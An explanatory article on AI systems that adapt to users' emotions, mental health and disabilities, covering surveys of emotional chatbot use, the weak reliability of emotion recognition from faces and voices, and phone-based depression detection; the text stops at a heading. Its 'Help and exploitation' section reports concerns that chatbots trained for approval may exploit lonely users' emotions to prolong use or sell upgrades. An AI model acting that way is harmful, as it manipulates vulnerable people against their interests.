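# AI systems that adapt to users' emotions, mental health and disabilities: benefits, privacy and emotional manipulation

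## What are AI systems that adapt to emotion, health and disability?

An adaptive system is software that changes its behaviour for a user based on what they have told it or what it has inferred about them. Film recommenders and map apps are examples. Systems that adapt to emotion, health and disability use more personal information about how someone feels, how well they are, and what they can see, hear, say or do. Engineers call the emotional side of this work affective computing. Its core technique is emotion recognition, which estimates a person's emotional state from signals such as face, voice, words or heart rate.

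These systems fall into three types. The first is mental health chatbots, which guide people through exercises from psychotherapy. For example, a student who cannot sleep before an exam might rate her mood at three out of ten and type that she is going to fail. The chatbot responds with an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to check gloomy predictions against the evidence. The next evening, it asks how the exam went.

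Aids for disabled people adapt to physical or cognitive needs that standard software serves badly. For example, ordinary voice assistants often fail to understand people with speech slurred by cerebral palsy. After a user records a few hundred phrases, a speech recogniser adjusts to their pronunciation, and they can then dictate messages and switch on the lights by voice.

The remaining group includes general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika, which companies sell as a friend, partner or confidant. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), an interview study with users of both products, 13 of the 15 ChatGPT users treated it mainly as a work tool or personal assistant, and 14 of the 15 Replika users came mainly for companionship, but the uses overlapped. One woman kept two Replikas, a "friend" for emotional connection and a "mentor" for her personal goals. About a third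 of the ChatGPT users had found some emotional use for it. One father went to ChatGPT for help with his son's medical problems and ended up confiding in it. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) suggests that emotional support often grows out of ordinary tasks in this way, because the assistant is always available and replies at once.

### The loop

A full adaptive system runs through five steps and then starts again.

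1. It collects signals. IEEE's *Emotion recognition* lists facial expression, voice, posture, text and bodily measurements such as heart rate and the electrical activity of the skin. Phones and wearables can add sleep and movement without asking the user to do anything, which researchers call passive sensing.
2. It estimates the person's state. The estimate may be a label such as "angry", or a position on two scales: valence, which is how pleasant the feeling is, and arousal, which is how activated the person is. For the man with cerebral palsy, the software estimates which word he meant.
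3. It chooses a response. Sometimes the estimate goes to a human being, a clinician or a teacher perhaps, who decides what to do. Sometimes it triggers the software's reply directly. Misreadings can harm people in both arrangements, as Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, point out.
4. It observes the result. The user answers, goes quiet, corrects a word or closes the app.
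5. It learns, so that the next response differs from the last.

Many products skip a step. A therapy chatbot that follows a fixed script never reaches the fifth step. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, tends to merge the second and third steps, since it can produce a fitting reply to the user's words without first writing down a label such as "anxious".

These systems also learn on two timescales. A system can store facts within one person's account and bring them up later, and its developer can train the next model on what users across all accounts liked. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, note that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, while people go on using them for months. What a system learns depends on its objective, the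 quantity its makers build or train it to increase. Two apps with the same sensors and the same estimates will come to behave differently if one learns from reported mood and the other from minutes of use.

### Declared and inferred states

Users give a system some information about themselves directly, by turning on a screen reader (software that reads the screen aloud), choosing larger type or rating their mood. The system infers other information from their behavior. For example, it might treat a flat voice as a sign of low mood, or a month of broken sleep as a sign of depression.

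Whether a system is told something by its user or infers it affects both the risk of error and the user's control. People aren't always truthful when they rate their mood, whether for an app or a doctor, but an inference adds a guess that may also be wrong. IEEE acknowledges, for example, that emotion recognition software trained mostly on faces from one population may perform poorly on another. Someone who turns on captions knows what the device has recorded and can turn them off again, while someone whose phone data is used to estimate depression may never learn of the estimate or get to correct it.

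The two kinds also overlap. A screen-reader setting is a declared preference, but any software that detects it can infer that the user is probably blind. The father in *Digital Companionship* asked about his son's condition, and from such questions a system can infer that the user is the worried parent of a sick child. Inferred data is information like this, which the system derived and the person did not supply.

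### From ELIZA to assistants with memory

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's own sentences back into questions. It didn't estimate users' feelings or keep anything after a session ended, but people confided in it anyway, which troubled Weizenbaum for years. Rosalind Picard, also at MIT, named the field in her 1997 book *Affective Computing*, arguing that machines able to recognise emotion and respond to it appropriately would make more effective partners. In the late 1990s she also found that people responded well to computers that performed empathy (Pillay, 2026, *‘We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands’*). As smartphones became common, researchers in the 2010s began searching data from their microphones, motion sensors and location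 trackers for signs of stress and depression. ChatGPT, a language-model chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, could respond to almost any sentence without a script, and from 2024 OpenAI gave it a memory that carried details from one chat into later ones.

### How common is emotional use?

Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census, before enrolling them in a month-long experiment with warmer and colder chatbots. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among those with any such use, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant and 5% a dedicated companion, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*; respondents could pick more than one product.

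Other surveys report figures from a tenth to two-thirds. They include Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), and the seven-country study by Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026). The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* has the widest reach, covering 70 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup poll of young people.

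| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Elon University | US adults who use the internet | "Significant" emotional or social use | 27% |
| Amat-Lefort and colleagues | 4,641 people in seven countries, November 2025 | Ever using a chatbot for emotional support | 28.9% on average, from about 20% (France, Germany, Netherlands) to 59% (UK) |
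| Collective Intelligence Project | People in 70 countries, 2025 | Emotional support at least once a month | 67% |
| Gault, on Gallup's poll | Over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |

Wording explains a good part of the spread. Amat-Lefort and colleagues told respondents beforehand that emotional support included managing stress, processing emotions and personal reflection, a definition broad enough to include asking for help with a stressful week. Their UK figure is nearly double that of Kirk and colleagues, and 45% of the users they found said they were experimenting out of curiosity. Results from surveys of American teenagers also vary with wording. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites one survey in which 13% used generative AI for emotional support and another in which 52% regularly used AI for companionship.

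The choice of respondents matters as much. Pew's 10% is a share of all US adults, including those who never use a chatbot. The Collective Intelligence Project also found that 43% of its respondents use AI for emotional support weekly and 15% daily. It calls its sample globally representative, but Pillay describes the same people as regular users of AI. The samples are also small, with about 1,000 respondents, or some 15 per country, in each of the three survey rounds behind the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*. The 67% is best read as a figure for people who already use AI often, and the UK survey is the safer guide to a whole population.

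Younger adults are much more likely to get emotional support from chatbots. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 do so, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64, and 2% of those 65 and older. Amat-Lefort and colleagues found that users were more likely than non-users to be married or partnered, highly educated and of higher social standing, so the typical user is not obviously isolated or without other support. About half used chatbots to manage stress and anxiety, and only 18% used them for company when lonely.

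Emotional use looks small in developers' own records. *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a study by OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming that drew on 1.5 million conversations and found that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, estimated that 2.9% of conversations were "affective", which it defines as personal exchanges in which people seek, for example, interpersonal advice, counselling, companionship or romantic roleplay. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a broader category and found that about 6% of sampled conversations came from people asking what they should do in their own lives, with health the largest topic and relationships third.

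These percentages do not contradict the surveys, because they measure shares of messages or conversations, while the surveys count people. Someone who asks for fifty recipes and confides once would count as an emotional user in a survey, but only a small share of their messages would be emotional. Automatic sorting can also hide mixed cases. Anthropic's guidance study filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so one like the father's might well have been classed as health. Even 1.9% of messages is a large number on a service with 700 million weekly users.

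### Measuring whether it helps

Researchers use randomised trials, which assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, to test whether these systems help users. A survey of users cannot show this, because people who confide in chatbots may have differed from everyone else to begin with. In trials of mental health apps, the comparison group is often a waitlist control, whose members get the treatment only after the trial ends. To compare trials that used different questionnaires, researchers report an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If depression scores have a standard deviation of five points and the treated group ends two points lower than the comparison group, the effect size is 0.4.

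### Help and exploitation

The information that makes a system useful also makes its user easier to exploit. If a chatbot estimates that someone is lonely and awake at two in the morning, it could use that estimate to suggest calling a sister the next day, or to prolong the conversation and mention the paid version. Google DeepMind researchers, quoted by Pillay, warned in October 2025 that loneliness can leave people more open to manipulation by systems that foster dependence. Anthropic has also raised the concern that AI might exploit users' emotions for engagement or revenue, whether because of its training or its developers' business incentives.

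Kirk and colleagues argue that a model trained for short-term appeal may learn to exploit people's susceptibility to social connection, without anyone intending it, because doing so earns approval. Picard told Pillay that she was "really troubled" by what companies were doing with technology she and her colleagues had developed to help people flourish.

Users cannot easily withhold information about their emotions, health or disabilities from these systems, because the help depends on it. For example, a speech recogniser cannot adapt to a man's cerebral palsy without storing, in some form, a record of how it affects his speech.

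## Can a machine tell what you feel?

Emotion recognition software measures things that feelings may affect, such as vocal pitch or word choice, and compares them with examples labelled by people. How reliable its estimates are depends as much on who labelled the examples as on which signal it measures.

### From signal to estimate

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) illustrates these steps with several speech models built on a standard plan. The signal was recorded speech, from 151,654 podcast segments by 2,172 speakers. A network called WavLM, which had already learned the general structure of speech from unlabelled recordings, turned each segment into features, a long list of numbers that capture properties such as tone and rhythm. Outside listeners provided the labels by rating how pleasant and how activated each speaker sounded. The researchers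 then adjusted the last layers of the network until its outputs came close to the listeners' ratings. The trained model could take a new recording and output one number for valence and one for arousal (which speech researchers often call activation).

Software that analyses faces works in much the same way. Some systems code individual muscle movements with the Facial Action Coding System, in which unit 4 lowers the brow and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Others work directly from the pixels. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) used a network that cuts the face out of a video six times a second, condenses each image into 1,024 numbers and tracks how these change. The network was trained on 247,292 YouTube clips labelled by English speakers in India, and it outputs 30 scores, each an estimate of the share of raters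 who would choose a given label. A score of 0.6 for anger means that about six raters in ten would call the face angry, though the person may feel something else.

For text, a language network converts a message or transcript into features, and the rest of the process is the same. In the EU's AI Act, "emotion recognition" covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, but engineers also use the term for text. Words and sound carry different information. In El-Tawil and colleagues' tests, the voice model was much better at estimating arousal on every set of recordings, while the text models were better at estimating valence in unscripted monologues.

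Bodily signals are the hardest to interpret. Software can compute features such as average heart rate from a wristband's readings, but *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) found that such measures do not reliably separate one emotion from another. Fear, anger and climbing stairs can all raise a person's heart rate.

The form of the output also limits which emotions a system can represent. Valence and arousal alone can't distinguish fear from anger, because both are unpleasant and highly activated. Choosing one category from a fixed list can separate them, but it can't record that someone is relieved and embarrassed at once.

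### How a language model does it

A general language model needs no dedicated emotion classifier. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models*, describe the usual design. Separate encoders turn images and sound into numbers, and adapters convert these into the same form that the model uses for text. The developer adds an instruction, such as a request to name the speaker's emotion, and the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

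$$r_i = \arg\max_{r \in V} \pi_\theta(r \mid X, Q, R_{<i})$$

Here X is the recording or message, Q the instruction, R<sub><i</sub> the answer so far and V the model's vocabulary. At each step the model π picks the most probable token given everything before it. It therefore generates an emotion label the same way it generates any other text, using what it has learned about how people talk about feelings. It can also add a reason or use a word that isn't on a predefined list.

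Despite this flexibility, researchers agree that general models without extra training often do worse at emotion than at other tasks that combine images, sound and text, according to Zhang and colleagues. Labelled examples are expensive because several people have to judge each one, and different datasets follow incompatible theories of emotion. Models must also handle conflicting signals, such as a cheerful sentence spoken in a trembling voice.

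### Whose feeling does the label record?

Some emotion labels come from acted recordings. A researcher asks an actor to express anger and labels the recording "anger", whatever the actor felt. Even acted expressions of the same emotion vary. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examines photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and reports moderately consistent facial expressions only for fear, happiness and surprise.

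Most large collections rely on emotion labels from outside observers, who can label thousands of recordings without meeting the speakers. Self-reports are much rarer. El-Tawil and colleagues knew of only two audio datasets in which speakers had rated their own feelings on scales.

Self-reports are also imperfect, because people may not notice what they feel or may lack words for it, a condition called alexithymia. Barrett and colleagues point out that no instrument can independently establish what someone feels, so researchers who report accuracy are measuring agreement with somebody's judgement. For an app meant to comfort its user, the user's own judgement is usually the relevant one.

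El-Tawil and colleagues tested whether models that had learned from observers could predict it. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}$$

In this formula, x stands for the speakers' ratings and y for the model's estimates, and the bars mark averages. The covariance, s<sub>xy</sub>, measures how far the two rise and fall together, and s² is the variance of each. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Suppose a speaker rates her mood in four recordings at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a nine-point scale, and a model estimates 6, 7, 8 and 9. The estimates rise by one point for every two-point rise in the ratings, so an ordinary correlation would be 1. But they are 2.5 points too high on average and cover only half the range. The covariance is 2.5, the variances are 5 and 1.25, and the coefficient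 is 5 / (5 + 1.25 + 6.25) = 0.4.

The researchers used two sets of recordings. MuSE contains 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers rated their feelings immediately afterwards. IEMOCAP contains acted conversations, and its actors rated themselves later, while watching the recordings. All the models in the table had been trained only on the podcast listeners' ratings.

| Recordings | Scale | Model | Agreement with observers | Agreement with the speaker |
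|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE | Arousal | WavLM (voice) | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE | Valence | Longformer (text) | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| IEMOCAP | Arousal | WavLM (voice) | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP | Valence | WavLM (voice) | 0.45 | 0.42 |

In the unscripted monologues, the voice model could estimate how activated a speaker sounded, but its estimates contained almost no information about how activated the speaker felt. This is mainly a problem with the labels. Agreement between human observers and the speakers themselves was −0.04 for arousal and 0.30 for valence on the same monologues, so a model that copied the observers perfectly would have done no better. The figures for IEMOCAP are probably higher because the actors rated themselves later, while watching themselves on video, which made them partly observers too.

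Valence was much easier to predict when the subject mattered to the speaker. The researchers had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, score each recording from 1 to 5 for personal significance. For recordings scored 5, the model's estimates of valence agreed with the speakers' own at 0.8 on MuSE and 0.7 on IEMOCAP. For those scored 1 or 2, agreement was near zero on MuSE and about 0.25 on IEMOCAP.

This result is encouraging for therapy chatbots, whose users mostly talk about things that matter to them, but it needs confirming. The same model sorted the recordings by significance and made the best predictions, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its significance scores by hand, for obvious errors. Part of the gain may also come from how concordance is calculated, since it tends to rise when the true ratings are more spread out. People discussing serious matters may well report stronger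 feelings, both good and bad. The researchers found almost no correlation between significance and valence, but that check would not detect an increase in extreme ratings at both ends.

Readers and writers of typed messages also disagree about what the writer felt. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 people held 2,148 customer service chats with what they thought was a chatbot. A hidden human operator wrote the replies and tried to leave the customer in a good, neutral or bad mood. Afterwards, the participants labelled their own emotions in their first conversation. Their labels differed notably from those of outside readers, but matched most closely for neutral messages, gratitude and anger. Customers usually put gratitude and anger into words, which may be why readers recognised them.

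Language models can now judge a writer's emotions from text about as well as a human stranger, and sometimes better. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events from people in the United States and the United Kingdom, who also reported which emotions they had felt and how strongly. Five strangers read each of 500 accounts and judged the writer's emotions. The researchers gave the same task to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3.5 and two models trained specially in psychology or emotion, PsyLLM and EmoLLaMA.

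They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of chosen labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that were chosen. For negative emotions, Claude scored 0.64 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.63, against 0.56 for the human readers. For positive emotions, the readers did better, scoring 0.62 against 0.56 for GPT-5.2 and 0.49 for Claude, although Claude scored slightly higher than the readers under another averaging method. The models often missed hope and gratitude. All six models estimated the intensity of feelings more accurately than the readers did.

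The human score is the average for individual readers, so the comparison doesn't show whether five readers together would beat the models. The material was also close to ideal, because the writers chose events that mattered to them and described them in about 95 words. Most models got worse at identifying negative emotions when the researchers had them write out the person's likely thoughts first, and GPT-5.2's score fell by 0.10. The models tended to use exaggerated emotional language in these accounts. A chatbot that did the same could make a user's bad afternoon seem like a crisis.

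### The dispute over faces

Much commercial software assumes that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger, a smile for happiness and a pout for sadness. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for six emotions and concluded that the link is real but weak. A meta-analysis of 47 studies and 3,599 people by Durán and Fernández-Dols found that the expected face appeared in 19% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 15% to 25% across emotions. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Barrett says people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry.

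Software has to infer anger from a scowl, so it matters how often people scowl when they are not angry. Most studies never reported this. Suppose that people are angry 5% of the time, and that they scowl in 25% of their angry moments and 5% of all others. In 2,000 moments, they would be angry in 100 and scowl in 25 of those. They would also scowl in 95 of the remaining 1,900. Only about one scowl in five would then come from anger, and the rest might come from concentration or bright sunlight.

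Smiles can also be a poor guide to happiness. Many psychologists have taken the Duchenne smile, with raised cheeks and creases at the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. Whether they were interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than how happy they said they were. People produce the textbook face far more often when they pose an emotion on request than when they feel it, so software trained on posed photographs learns to recognize expressions that seldom occur. Barrett and colleagues wrote that the companies' technology "detects facial movements, not emotional expressions".

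Cowen and colleagues think that research on six textbook faces misses most of what faces express, so they filmed 45,231 reactions to 2,185 short videos of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes, and asked viewers which of 34 emotions they felt. Facial movements predicted at least 12 distinct kinds of reported experience. When the researchers averaged many people's reactions to each video, facial movements predicted the average reported feeling with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan.

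With one person's face, the correlation with that average fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. One viewer laughs at a practical joke while another sits still, and only averaging cancels out such differences. The high correlations are therefore useful to a film studio that wants to know how audiences react to a scene. An app that adapts to one user must rely on a single face, where correlations are low and the two camps' data hardly conflict. Even these low correlations may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers told viewers to use their faces expressively. Some of the researchers worked at Hume AI, a company that builds emotion recognition software.

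In a related study, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers had 5,833 people in six countries imitate photographed expressions and rate what they conveyed. A neural network found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning in the results. This shows that people read a great deal into faces, but checking whether they read them correctly would require knowing what the people in the photographs felt.

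Barrett and colleagues do not rule out better software. They suggest recording individuals across many situations, noting their posture, voice, surroundings and what they say they feel, so that a system could learn what a given movement means for one person in one setting. Such a system would need to collect far more about its user than a webcam does.

### What current models score

Recent benchmarks test language models on video and sound. *E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has 12,314 questions about 2,524 videos. Some questions are about the emotion a person on screen expresses, and others are about the emotion a scene evokes in viewers. The table gives the share of correct answers for five of the strongest models of the 16 tested, averaged over questions about single videos and pairs of videos.

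| Model | Expressed emotion | Evoked emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 62.4% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.2% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.8% | 54.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.1% | 40.1% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude worked from the pictures without sound. Although AffectGPT was built for emotion, it scored 40.0% on expressed emotion, no better than guessing. All the models did poorly at comparing two videos, and the best result on expressed emotion was 54.9%. They did better at rating clips on scales, and Qwen3-Omni's ratings of expressed valence had a correlation of about 0.75 with human ratings.

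Cameras and microphones often miss part of the signal, such as when a user turns away or mutes the sound. *Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces the MIME benchmark to test models on this problem, using 2,000 clips in seven emotion categories. Most of the clips have the face degraded or the picture or sound removed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, reached an F1 of 46.6 out of 100, followed by Doubao Seed 2.0 (45.3), Qwen3.5-Plus (42.6) and Qwen3.5-27B (41.0). The OpenAI models tested were small, cheap ones, namely GPT-5 mini (33.5), GPT-5 nano (27.0) and GPT-5.4 nano (26.2).

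Missing information explains only some of these errors. With face, body, scene and sound intact, the most accurate model, Doubao, was right 51% of the time. GPT-5 mini was right on 27% of the intact clips and 50% of those with no picture. Each condition used different clips, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the picture sometimes led the model to wrong answers. Disgust was the hardest emotion to identify, and no model recognized more than 21% of the cases.

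Companies have since released stronger models, so these scores may understate what is now possible. The labels are a more lasting problem because they record what outsiders thought the speakers felt. The footage in this field also typically comes from films and television, according to Zhang and colleagues. Gao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to help draft their labels, had people check them, and then tested GPT-5.4 against them. A perfect score would show that a model agrees with a panel of viewers about performances, and El-Tawil and colleagues' results show that such agreement can be a poor guide to a speaker's own feelings.

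### Errors by culture and ethnic group

A model that works in one country can fail completely in another. When Cowen and colleagues trained a model on American reactions and applied it to average Japanese expressions, the correlation between its predictions and what Japanese viewers reported was 0.01, compared with 0.80 for a model trained on the Japanese data.

Most of the failure came from differences in how intense people's expressions were. Expressions of joy, disgust and amusement were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan. When the researchers adjusted for this by subtracting each country's average from its scores and dividing by their standard deviation, the American model's correlation in Japan rose from 0.01 to 0.67. They concluded that the same movements mean much the same in both places but differ in strength. However, the Japanese sample was only 61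 people, who each watched about 274 videos.

Posed expressions overlap across cultures too. In *The expression of awe*, students from China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States acted out 22 emotions, and 63% of the elements of their awe expressions were shared. But all of these groups have wide contact with foreign media. Evidence from more isolated societies gives less support to the idea of universal expressions. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little sign of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. Barrett and colleagues cite research in which Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western textbooks call fear.

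The labellers' background is another source of error. *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* notes that people read the expressions of their own cultural group more accurately than those of others. A system that learns from one country's labellers will therefore also learn their misreadings of other groups.

Errors by ethnic group need separate tests. A Japanese American may use her face much as other Americans do, yet software trained on few Asian faces may measure its movements badly, or the people who labelled the training data may have applied stereotypes to people who look like her. Cowen and colleagues checked their annotations for bias by racial group and reported finding none. That is reassuring about one research dataset, but it isn't evidence about the products on sale. People whose disabilities change how their faces move or their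 voices sound face a similar risk of being misread.

To adjust for Japanese culture, an app would have to ask about a user's background or guess it, and it would still misjudge a Japanese user with an unusually expressive face. Comparing users with their own past behaviour avoids the stereotype but requires a longer record of each person.

### What an estimate can support

A person's words are the best source for judging whether they feel good or bad, if they are describing something that matters to them. Even then, the good results come mainly from English speakers, and the system can only work with what the person chooses to disclose. A system can also use someone's voice to estimate fairly well how agitated they sound to others, which could help a call centre decide when to bring in a supervisor, but the voice is a poor guide to how agitated the caller feels.

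A single facial expression supports much weaker conclusions, especially across cultures, and a pulse reading shows that the body is working harder but not why. Neither justifies an app telling its user that she is angry or afraid, or acting on that assumption.

Asking users how they feel is often simpler than inferring it. A student who rates her mood at three out of ten before an exam gives her chatbot better evidence than her webcam could. If she tires of the question or answers carelessly, the chatbot could use an estimate from her messages to help choose when to ask again.

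## Can it detect depression, other conditions or a disability?

An episode of depression typically lasts three to six months, so software that looks for one can draw on weeks of data instead of a single facial expression. It can also use behaviour that has little to do with showing emotion, such as when a person gets up or how often they ring friends. Like software that detects emotion, it learns from labelled examples, and the labels usually come from a questionnaire or a clinician's diagnosis.

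### From phone data to a depression score

MONDY, a German study of adults with recurrent depression, illustrates the conversion. Fifteen people wore a Samsung smartwatch and ran an app on their phones for up to a year. Every evening they rated two core symptoms, loss of interest and low mood, from 0 to 10, which gave a score out of 20. Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, describe how they turned the recordings into 130 features to set against that score:

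- The watch's motion sensor showed how much a person moved, how broken up the activity was and how regular its daily rhythm was.
- Its optical sensor timed the gaps between heartbeats. Software computed how much these gaps varied, and a neural network used them to estimate hours of sleep.
- The phone logged the number and length of calls, how many different people they involved, missed calls, and time spent in messaging and social media apps.
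- Participants answered a spoken prompt for 30 to 60 seconds a day. Software measured the loudness, steadiness and timbre of the voice and ignored the words.
- Gaps in the data became features too, because people may stop wearing a watch or charging it as they get worse.

A model then looks for combinations of features that go with high scores. The simplest models multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. If a man's bad weeks have tended to come with little sleep and few calls, those two features get large weights, and his estimated score rises when the pattern returns.

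*Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of this approach. More than half concerned depression, and the rest covered anxiety disorders, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and a few other conditions. The studies were mostly small and short. The median was about 60 participants, and 19 studies collected data for a week or less. Only one tested its model on data from outside the study.

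### The headline accuracy

Two figures describe how well a yes-or-no detector works:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN + FP}$$

True positives (TP) are people with the condition whom the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. True negatives (TN) are people without the condition whom it doesn't flag, and false positives (FP) are those it does. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who are flagged, and specificity is the share of people without it who are not. A developer can usually raise one while lowering the other by changing how strong a signal must be to trigger an alarm.

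*The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 studies, nearly all of which used wristbands or watches. It estimated that the AI systems correctly identified 89% of depressed people (sensitivity) and 93% of healthy people (specificity).

Those figures come from far fewer people than the number of studies suggests. By the reviewers' count, 11 of the 16 studies used Depresjon, a public dataset of wrist movements from 55 people, 23 of them depressed. (Their list of studies fits a count of ten better, since the eleventh study followed a separate group of adolescents.) Ten of the 14 studies behind the headline figures used Depresjon, and the other four had 239 participants in total. The review's total of 1,189 patients therefore counts many people repeatedly.

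Results from the same 55 people also vary widely. One team reported a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, while another got 0.65 and 0.78 with its best model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first result stands out because that team used only night-time data. How the teams divided the recordings may also matter. The first team had 3,574 samples from the 55 people, whereas the second had one per person. If parts of one person's recording end up in both the training and test data, a model can score well by recognising that person's habits without learning anything about depression.

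The evidence for predicting depressive episodes is even more limited. It comes from three datasets in two studies, with a pooled sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of only 0.65.

### How many alarms are right?

Even if the headline accuracy held up, most alarms could still be wrong. Suppose an employer or insurer screens 10,000 people, of whom 5% are depressed. The detector correctly flags 89% of the 500 depressed people (445) and wrongly flags 7% of the 9,500 others (665), so only 40% of its 1,110 alarms are right. With the episode-prediction figures, it would raise 430 true alarms and 3,325 false ones, so about 11% would be right.

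The general formula, where p is the share of people who have the condition, is:

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

The result depends heavily on p, which statisticians call the base rate:

| Share of people with the condition | Alarms right at 0.89 and 0.93 | Alarms right at 0.86 and 0.65 |
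|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 2% |
| 5% | 40% | 11% |
| 20% | 76% | 38% |
| 45% | 91% | 67% |

Liu and colleagues used 20% in their illustration, which might suit a clinic whose patients already have symptoms. Episode prediction also makes more sense for people with a history of depression than for a whole workforce. In the 5% example, the detector misses 55 depressed people, so a negative result doesn't rule out depression.

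The harm from a false alarm depends on what the app does next. Asking 665 healthy people how they have been sleeping is a small nuisance, but sending them to a psychiatrist wastes appointments that ill people need. Liu and colleagues conclude that doctors can't yet use these models as an independent diagnostic tool.

### Following one person over time

A monitoring app has to tell one patient's bad weeks from her better ones, which is harder than telling depressed people from healthy ones. Long studies of this are rare. Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*, searched 12,997 records for studies that had followed diagnosed patients for at least 12 weeks, and found nine. Four reported accuracy, which ranged from 81% to 91%. Only one distinguished states such as worsening, relapse and recovery.

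The MONDY researchers used a stricter test. They built a separate model for each patient, trained it on at least 60 days of data and tested it on the following weeks, so no later data entered the training. The model had to be more accurate than a baseline that always guessed the patient's average score from the training period. A model that had learned only that someone usually scores about 12 would do no better than this baseline. The models estimated each evening's score using that day's sensor readings, which is still easier than predicting a relapse the following week.

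Four of the 15 patients had too little data. Among the other 11, a linear model and a more flexible method called a random forest each beat the average for eight patients. Seven patients benefited from both models, one from only the linear model, one from only the random forest, and two from neither.

Most of the gains were tiny. The linear models reduced the average error by 0.05 to 1.23 points on the 20-point scale, and by less than a quarter of a point for six of the eight patients. Before the study, the researchers had decided that a model should explain at least 30% of the variation in a patient's scores and be wrong by less than one point on average. No patient's model met this standard, so they tested instead for any statistically reliable improvement over the average.

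Some of that improvement may have come from calendar data rather than the sensors. The models also received the date and the time elapsed since the study began, while the baseline, each patient's old average, used neither. If a patient recovered gradually over the year, a model could be more accurate than her old average just by following the trend. Schreynemackers and colleagues found that the linear models relied on these calendar features more than the random forests did.

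The useful signals also differed from person to person. In the linear models, heart rate variation was prominent for two patients and app use for another, while gaps in the data helped estimate mood for four. Regularity of movement came closest to a common signal, but it helped little for one patient. An app would therefore have to learn each user's pattern separately. In this design, that meant asking each patient to rate their mood every evening for two months, to estimate what they could have kept reporting themselves. The strongest argument for the sensors is that they might keep working when a user stops answering, but the user may also stop wearing the watch at that point.

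### Listening for depression

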